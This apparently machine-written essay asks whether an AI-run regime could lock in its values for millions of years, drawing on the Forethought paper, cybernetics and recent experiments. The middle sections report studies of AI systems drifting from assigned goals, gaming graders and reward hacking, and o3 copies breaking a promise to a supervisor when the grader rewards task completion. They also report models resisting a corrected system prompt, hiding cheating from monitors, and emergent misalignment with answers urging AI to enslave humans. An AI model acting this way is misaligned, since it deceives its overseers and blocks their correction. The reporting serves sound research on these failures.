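The Forethought paper treats its claims about storing goals, and about how a dominant regime could defend itself, as solid. It is less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored goals. It considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, and it finds no credible objection to total stability. But it acknowledges that its arguments do not identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

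They are most confident about a regime lasting millions of years on Earth, because it could do so with "complete stagnation". Such a regime could keep its goals by ceasing to adapt. To last for trillions of years, a regime would have to leave Earth, which would take considerable technological progress. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they still think a regime could more likely than not last that long, and they suggest that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

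Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, had already argued that an advanced AI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently. Riedel assumes that the AI's goals are already stable, which Hanson disputes.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew on Riedel's notes in *Weak point in “most important century”*, an essay about the weaknesses of his own case for the importance of this century. He imagines digital people living in a virtual world that resets itself whenever anything important changes. Such a world could keep its goals for a very long time, but a complete reset would also erase whatever its inhabitants had learned since the last one. Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a serious possibility, though he is "far from confident" in his reasoning about it.

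MacAskill presents the design more confidently in his 2025 essay. He would reload the original AI to check that later ones had kept their goals as they learned, but he offers no new way for the original to tell goal drift from a correct response to facts it doesn't know. Researchers can begin to use current models to study how often learning shifts an AI's goals.

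## Do today's AI systems keep their goals while they learn?

The proposal for AI officials assumes that an AI can learn enough to improve a regime's methods without changing its own goals. Researchers can test this on current systems, though only over short periods, and the results depend on how the system learns.

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can learn in two ways. Training changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. It can also learn in context, by reading instructions, documents and the record of its own earlier work, while its weights stay the same. Deleting that text removes everything the model learned from it, so an official that learns only in context is easy to reset. To undo training, engineers have to restore a saved copy, which also loses anything useful the model has learned since.

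Nobody can yet determine a model's goals from its weights, so most of these experiments create a conflict between two aims and record which one the model's behaviour serves.

### New skills overwrite old ones

Neural networks face a tradeoff between keeping old skills and learning from new data, known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Different tasks share the same weights, so adjusting the weights for a new task can ruin performance on an old one. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

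In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. Let θ*ᵢ be the value of weight *i* after the network has learned task A. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here *L*_B is the error on task B, *F*ᵢ estimates how much task A depends on weight *i*, and λ sets how strongly to protect task A. The penalty acts like a set of springs that pull the weights back towards their old values, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most for task A.

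Suppose a network has a single weight, θ. The network does task A best when θ is 0 and task B best when θ is 1, and its error on task B is (θ − 1)²/2. The formula then sets θ to 1/(1 + λ*F*). Without protection, θ moves to 1 and the network forgets task A. If λ*F* is 9, θ moves only to 0.1, so the network keeps task A but hardly learns task B. A real network can partly avoid this trade-off by using weights that the old task doesn't need, but fewer of those remain as tasks accumulate.

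Networks can also lose plasticity when nothing protects their old weights. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported on networks that learned up to 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about as good as a much simpler linear model. The researchers prevented the decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. (New recruits did something similar for the organizations in March's model.)

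Sutton has since co-founded a company to build AI that learns continuously. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. Most recent work on language models is less optimistic. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that updates usually overwrite earlier skills and that the standard remedies are hard to scale up. Those remedies include penalties like Kirkpatrick's, rehearsing old examples, and training the new model to imitate the old one. *From Weights to Features* (2026) warns that strongly protecting earlier skills can leave a model unable to learn new tasks, so a low rate of forgetting doesn't by itself make a method successful.

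These studies measure skills, but developers also use training to shape a model's goals, and later training could overwrite those too. A regime might try to protect its officials' goals with a penalty like Kirkpatrick's. But engineers estimate *F*ᵢ from a sample of old cases, so the penalty would mainly preserve the officials' behaviour in similar cases. It would be less effective in the unforeseen cases that a permanent regime has to worry about.

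Engineers can also keep a model's weights fixed and have it store new lessons as text. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) studies models that do this, for example by storing descriptions of skills. This approach suits the Forethought design because a supervisor can read and delete that text. But a model with frozen weights can still drift from its goal because of what it reads.

### Drift during a long task

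An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a trading account. It usually gets its goal from a system prompt, a text that the operator writes and the agent reads first. As the agent works, emails, data and a record of its own actions are added after that prompt in the text it reads.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one of two goals, maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both. News stories and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score compares the agent's investments under this pressure with its investments without it. If an agent without pressure puts 80% of its budget into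 stocks that fit its assigned goal, and under pressure puts in 60%, it scores 0.2.

After 30 simulated quarters, agents meant to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents meant to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

The stronger prompt was not enough in another experiment, where the agents first had to pursue profit as a means to an end and then return to their real goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel. Its new investments showed no drift in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares.

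To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They infer that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is in the record of their past behaviour, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

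*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure to abandon profit, every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. This is a large improvement in about a year, although part of it may come from a clearer prompt.

The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a version with a temporary 32-quarter goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares.

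This matters for any design that relies on resets, because a fresh copy of an official would usually have to read its predecessor's records to do the job, and those records could pass on any drift. The regime would have to check the records as well as the official, and an official that had hidden its drift could have written misleading records.

Resistance to drift can also make a mistaken goal harder to correct. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt as if the goal had always been to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. A founder might welcome such persistence in an official whose goal was right from the start.

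Arike and colleagues tested only goals that an operator writes into a prompt, not goals that a model acquires through training. Trained goals are closer to those the Forethought paper describes for the judges and officials.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change a model's behaviour in areas that the training data never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

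Training on insecure code was not enough to cause the change. The same kind of training had almost no broad effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have generalized from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not just from the code.

In the same year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to malicious characters, and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it. This is encouraging for a regime, provided that somebody notices the change in time and still has an unaffected model for comparison.

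Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to teach a model the narrow task without the broad effect by changing how fast it learned at different stages, but found no good way to do this. Narrow training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated test questions. The model's activity before the narrow training also helped predict how well it behaved on particular questions afterwards.

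Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had warned that learning could change an AI's goals if those goals were mixed up with the rest of its thinking. These studies suggest that the goals of current language models are mixed up in this way. If the goals were in a separate part that learning left alone, training on code shouldn't have changed what the models said about ruling the world.

Training can also have broad effects that developers want. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models and suspect their training data were not good enough for those models.

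### Training to please the grader

Reinforcement learning has become a major part of how developers train language models. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this training mostly to make models more capable, so it is a good test of whether a model can improve its methods while its goals stay the same.

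A model may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. This is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style the grader preferred according to its documents, the researchers could conclude that the model favored the grader over users. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular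 party, and it usually identified that party correctly.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader in its conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The copies' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

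Another experiment gave the model a reason to lie. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
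|---|---|---|
| Early copy of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late copy was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved its character.

Models that cheat on their tasks show the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. When it believed that the grader preferred a certain coding style, its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

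Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the results, including that the later copies of o3 remembered the invented documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for them. But they studied a single training run, and these copies lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives the models it releases.

But safety training may not solve the problem. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong aim is to add training cases in which that aim leads to a low score. A model with the wrong aim will still score well in those cases if it correctly guesses what the grader wants.

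### Why traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such traits follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

*T* is the average level of a trait, such as flattery, in the model's answers. Each answer has a score *s* for the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The second term is zero for any trait that an observer can judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model gives it. Only the covariance remains, so a trait spreads if answers that have it tend to become more likely, even if the grader never checks for it.

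Training that rewards only accuracy can also make a model flatter users more. For example, half of a model's answers might flatter the user, with 60% of the flattering answers correct, compared with 40% of the blunt ones. If a training step makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely, flattering answers rise from 50% to 51% of the total. If training continued this way until only correct answers were left, 60% of them would be flattering.

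Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with hints from a user, some of them wrong. The grader rewarded only correct answers. Estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change in how much the wrong hints swayed the model. But the equation is true by definition, so the match mainly confirms that the researchers can measure its terms accurately. Developers cannot use the equation to predict which traits will go along with high scores.

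Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several training set-ups. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to predict that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is rare at first.

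A simple example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a single task. In 100 of them it uses a trick that works only on that task, in 10 it figures out what the grader rewards, and both approaches succeed. Training then reinforces the trick ten times as often as reasoning about the grader. If the 1,000 attempts are instead spread over 100 tasks, each with its own trick, training reinforces each trick only once but still reinforces reasoning about the grader 10 times.

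Real training is already very varied. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that it covers about a million environments and that large runs last for weeks. If the prediction is right, training officials to handle every kind of problem could also make them more likely to serve whoever grades them.

One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that cheating no longer means defying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this reduces the broader damage but can still have undesirable effects. Punishing the cheating that a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* by directing what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which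 they delete after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors missed, but they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

### From hours to centuries

An experiment that lasts a few hours can show that a model drifts, but showing that a model will not drift for centuries takes far more evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in 240 runs, but by the usual statistical standard, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% per run. At that rate, an AI official that did one such job a day would drift about once every 80 days. To show that it would drift less than once in a thousand years, researchers would need about 1.1 million runs without drift.

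Computers could carry out a million runs, but making the runs resemble the situations officials would face centuries later would be much harder. Frequent resets would lower the standard officials must meet, because a lapse would spoil one day's work rather than the whole future, unless the official did something irreversible that day or left misleading records.

An official that seeks reward behaves well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. More runs, or even a thousand years of obedience under supervision, would therefore not show whether it was loyal to the founders' goals or only to the grader. The difference would appear if someone else took control of the grading.

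Today's failures are also only weak evidence that drift is unavoidable. Newer models resisted pressure that had swayed older ones a year before, and developers train current models quickly, for commercial use. A regime that put stability first could train its officials more slowly, test them for longer and reject any design that drifted. The experiments apply most directly to AI that learns the way today's language models do, and future systems may learn differently.

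A regime that distrusted training could freeze its officials' weights permanently. That would prevent the changes that Betley and Højmark found, but the officials could absorb later discoveries only by reading about them. Large language models have existed for less than a decade, so nobody knows whether a frozen one could still do useful work after a century of new science.

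## Would a regime with no rivals still need to adapt?

AI officials that stopped learning would eventually struggle with anything truly new. The more new things they had to deal with, the more this would matter. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on how machines and living things regulate themselves, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a system needs to handle a given number of disturbances.

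### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby described a game for two players. The first picks a row of a table, the second sees that choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In this version the first player is the world and the second is a government:

| | Open the granaries | Close the borders | Call up the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Calm | Ruin | Unrest |
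| Plague | Unrest | Calm | Ruin |
| Invasion | Ruin | Unrest | Calm |

A government that can make all three responses can keep the country calm whatever happens. If it has no granaries, a famine will cause at least unrest. If it can only call up the army, each of the three threats leads to a different outcome, and the government can't control which one it gets.

In this table, no response has the same outcome against two different threats. Each response can therefore bring calm against at most one threat, and three responses against at most three. The same limit applies to every other outcome, so a government with three responses and nine threats must accept at least three different outcomes. Whenever no response has the same outcome against two threats, the number of outcomes is at least the number of threats divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

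A government that wants the same outcome every time therefore has to vary what it does. This supports the sceptics' claim that a regime loses control if it suppresses new methods while new threats keep coming. It also fits the reply that a regime can keep its goals fixed by changing its methods.

But one response can sometimes deal with many threats. Ashby contrasted a fencer without armour, who has to parry each thrust differently, with a tortoise, whose shell stops both bites and blows. If each response can produce the same outcome against up to *k* threats, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of threats divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. With nine threats, three responses and a *k* of 3, the minimum falls to one.

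Heylighen and Joslyn explain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* that a controller with such buffers doesn't always need as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium finds food and escapes poisons with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. They still advise maximizing variety, because the number of possible disturbances is unlimited.

A regime can also eliminate some of the threats in the table. If it conquers everyone who could invade, it needs only granaries and border closures. It might eliminate more threats by halting the research that leads to new weapons.

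### How dominance removes threats

In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that has uncontested military and economic power, can make as many loyal AI agents as it needs, and tries to stay in control. They argue that it could escape four things that have brought down governments or changed their values.

Foreign intervention can end a regime. Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without attacking it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no other countries.

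The second is succession, which AI rulers could avoid because they don't age. Not ageing may matter less than it seems, though. The paper mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

New technology can also favour new values. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would end once people had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one power was so far ahead that no invention could let a weak faction overtake it.

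Revolts succeed when soldiers and police desert the regime, or when rebels defeat them. Loyal AI forces wouldn't desert, and they could outnumber and watch everyone else. By the paper's estimate, $10 an hour was enough in 2022 to rent computing power at least roughly equal to a human brain's. At that price, using an AI to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If the price of computing fell sixfold per decade, the slow end of the historical range, the cost would drop to about $2,400 a year after twenty years.

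Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that a regime would need to go so far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or settling in space beyond its reach. But an AI that watches for these threats may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing, so the regime would have to keep its own AI as capable as any other or ban anything better.

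### Disasters and stagnation

An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption threatens civilization mainly because dust could block sunlight for years and kill the crops. Machines with nuclear power or stored energy could keep running, and they would not catch diseases. This protects the institution but not always its purpose, since a theocracy run by machines could outlive all its believers.

Stagnation would make stability even easier, because officials who met few new situations would have little to learn. But halting technology removes both threats and responses from Ashby's table. Changes in the sun will kill all plants and animals on Earth within one or two billion years, and a regime that halted technology too early might be unable to leave.

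Stagnation would be much safer for a regime that had already become dominant everywhere. Tokugawa Japan stagnated while it still had potential rivals abroad, which left it unprepared for better-armed foreigners.

The paper lists three exceptions, even for a dominant regime that can travel through space: a powerful alien civilization, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. According to the paper, any meeting with aliens is probably billions of years away, so none of these is likely to matter over a million years.

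### How safe would it have to be?

A million years is 10,000 centuries. If the regime faces the same risk of falling, *r*, in each century, it has an even chance of lasting that long when (1 − *r*)^10,000 = 0.5, which makes *r* about 0.007%. A state with an even chance of lasting 200 years faces a risk of about 29% a century, roughly 4,000 times as high.

How well it must adapt depends on how often it meets a new kind of threat:

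| A new kind of threat appears | Number in a million years | Share that may destroy the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Every century | 10,000 | 0.007% |
| Every 100 centuries | 100 | 0.7% |
| Every 1,000 centuries | 10 | 7% |
| Once in a million years | 1 | 50% |

A regime can therefore survive longer by becoming worse at adapting, if this makes threats rare enough. Suppose a flexible regime meets a new threat every century and has a 99% chance of surviving each one. It has practically no chance of lasting a million years. A rigid regime that has only a 90% chance of surviving each new threat, but meets one every 100,000 years, has a 35% chance of lasting the million years.

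The limit of 0.007% per century covers all dangers, including natural ones. Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or 0.01%. If that risk stayed constant, it would by itself reduce the chance of lasting a million years to 37%. A regime run by machines would have to survive most of the disasters that would end humanity. If it survived nine in ten, its natural risk would be 0.001% per century, leaving 0.006% for all other dangers.

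No track record could confirm that a regime was this safe. Even after a thousand years without a collapse, the risk could still be as high as 26% a century, at the 95% confidence level. Anyone confident in such a regime would have to rely on arguments that the causes of collapse had gone, and those arguments could be wrong.

### The period before dominance

None of this helps a regime until it becomes dominant. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

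Human institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Rigidity would be dangerous in such a period. Hannan and Freeman measured an organization's inertia against how fast its surroundings change, and by that standard every government would suddenly become more inert. A regime that took ten years to approve a new defence could face a century's worth of new weapons before it finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a possible fleet of deadly insect-sized drones, one for each person on Earth, that would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

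Competition would also put pressure on a regime to change its goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries willing to take shortcuts on safety or ethics could pull ahead, and that more careful countries might lower their standards to keep up. A government trying to preserve its values might have to give up some of them to win.

But fast growth could make one country dominant quickly. In a toy example from the same paper, two economies follow the same curve, e^(*t*²), with one a unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the other when *t* is 1, and about 150 times as large when *t* is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. A country might therefore need to adapt well for only a few decades before its lead protected it.

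The risk of falling in those decades still lowers a regime's odds of lasting. If a regime has a 30% chance of falling before it becomes dominant, its later risk must stay below about 0.003% a century, about half the limit given earlier, for it to have an even chance of lasting a million years. If the early risk is above 50%, the regime can't have an even chance, however low its later risk is.

### Would one power ever win?

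The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib doubt that the conditions for lock-in will arise. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. They object that the lock-in argument relies on a strong assumption, that there will be a single dominant institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman state this assumption openly. They claim only that such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

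Goldstein and Salib also point out that early leads often fade. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries, but neither dominates world markets today. This is a good reason to doubt that an early leader will become dominant, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after one did. Standard Oil was subject to a government that could break it up, while a world government would have nobody above it.

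Robin Hanson makes a similar objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine immortal beings who keep competing with one another. He thinks a takeover would require one AI to leap far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he doubts will happen. Even a power that ruled Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, though that would still give it far more than a million years without them.

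Hanson does worry about another route to lock-in, because he thinks central powers strong enough to regulate competition between nations could make values converge much faster than competition would. He therefore mainly doubts that a sudden takeover would happen, and governments might still create a dominant power on purpose.

Karnofsky had already answered an earlier criticism from Hanson's blog. He agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he suggests three ways this competition could end. Whoever first developed AI that automates science might turn a lead of a few months into one equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving each other alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

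Only the first of these requires a single winner. In the other two, a regime would have rivals but be safe from them, and could stagnate within its borders.

Competition might not keep the future open even if it continued. Karnofsky thinks it could fill the galaxy with whichever beings are hardest-working and most aggressive, a fairly predictable outcome. He adds that an open society has repeated chances to lock itself in, and may never reopen once it does. If the chance of lock-in is 1% each century, the chance that it happens within 10,000 years is 63%. This argument has the same form as the sceptics' argument that a rigid regime must eventually fall, and the same weakness, since an open society might find ways to reduce the chance over time.

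### Errors that no competitor exposes

A regime with no rivals could hold false beliefs for a very long time. Belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe, and fascism lost its hold through war, not argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the practical need to survive has limited how many egregious falsehoods people believe, and that this limit could weaken as survival depends less on what people believe.

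Goldstein and Salib point out that democracies have another check, because voters can remove a government when they see that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. They think this check will matter more in the far future, when a dictator might live for a very long time and keep a bad policy throughout.

They also argue that avoiding unwelcome moral truths puts people at a disadvantage. Someone who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there without passing them on, while those who stay and argue risk changing their minds but can also win converts. This is a reason for hope when many groups compete, but a dominant regime could forbid the arguments everywhere and have no rival to lose influence to.

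A regime with no rivals can still be harmed by some of its errors. If officials don't repair a badly built dam because they believe it is safe, it will eventually break, and they can learn from the disaster if it is small enough. They are less likely to notice errors about rare events. Suppose the official doctrine is that no large asteroid will ever strike the Earth. The regime might see no evidence against this for a hundred thousand years, and by then it might have stopped maintaining its telescopes.

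### Threats from inside the regime

A regime with no rivals could still face threats from within. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI agents may have their own goals, which could bring them into the same kinds of conflict with leaders that human subjects have. They also suggest that new technology might make powerful weapons so cheap that rulers would have more to fear from citizens than they do now. The regime could try to ban such weapons, but it would still need its AI officials.

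Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention when they discuss how much control a dominant institution would need. A hack that would do only local harm in a more decentralized world might cause worldwide damage if power were centralized. Spare copies at many sites don't help against an attacker who has found a flaw in the software they all use.

Some faults might spread without an attacker, much as biological viruses evolve without a designer. Error correction could prevent copying errors, but AI systems that do different jobs would still learn different things, and one of them might develop a bad habit that others copied. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect regular resets and testing to catch this. The regime would therefore have to keep its testing up to date, at least until its systems stop changing.

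### Survival or performance?

When a regime has rivals, performing badly is dangerous. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one grows by 1% a year while the other grows by 2%. After a century the second is 2.7 times as rich, and after three centuries it is 19 times as rich and can probably afford to conquer the first. If the second country didn't exist, the first would have the same economy but wouldn't face that threat.

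People under a regime with no rivals would still be poorer than they could have been. Goldstein and Salib argue that even a planner with very advanced AI would have trouble running an economy well, because people couldn't put much of what it needed to know into words. Markets draw this knowledge out by letting people choose among goods at different prices. A dominant regime could waste resources on a huge scale for thousands of years and remain in what Holling called perverse resilience.

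Failing to adapt would mostly make a regime with no rivals perform worse. It would threaten the regime's survival only if it left the regime unable to deal with the few things that could still destroy it, such as flaws in its AI, dangerous weapons in private hands and rare natural disasters. The regime could let its farms, schools and medicine stagnate as long as it could still deal with those dangers. It would have much less room for failure if its dominance was incomplete, because a rival could exploit any weakness.

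How much the founders would mind the regime performing badly depends on what they wanted. A regime meant to keep one family in power could perform terribly and still succeed, but if the founders wanted everyone to be healthy and prosperous, it could last a million years without achieving that goal.
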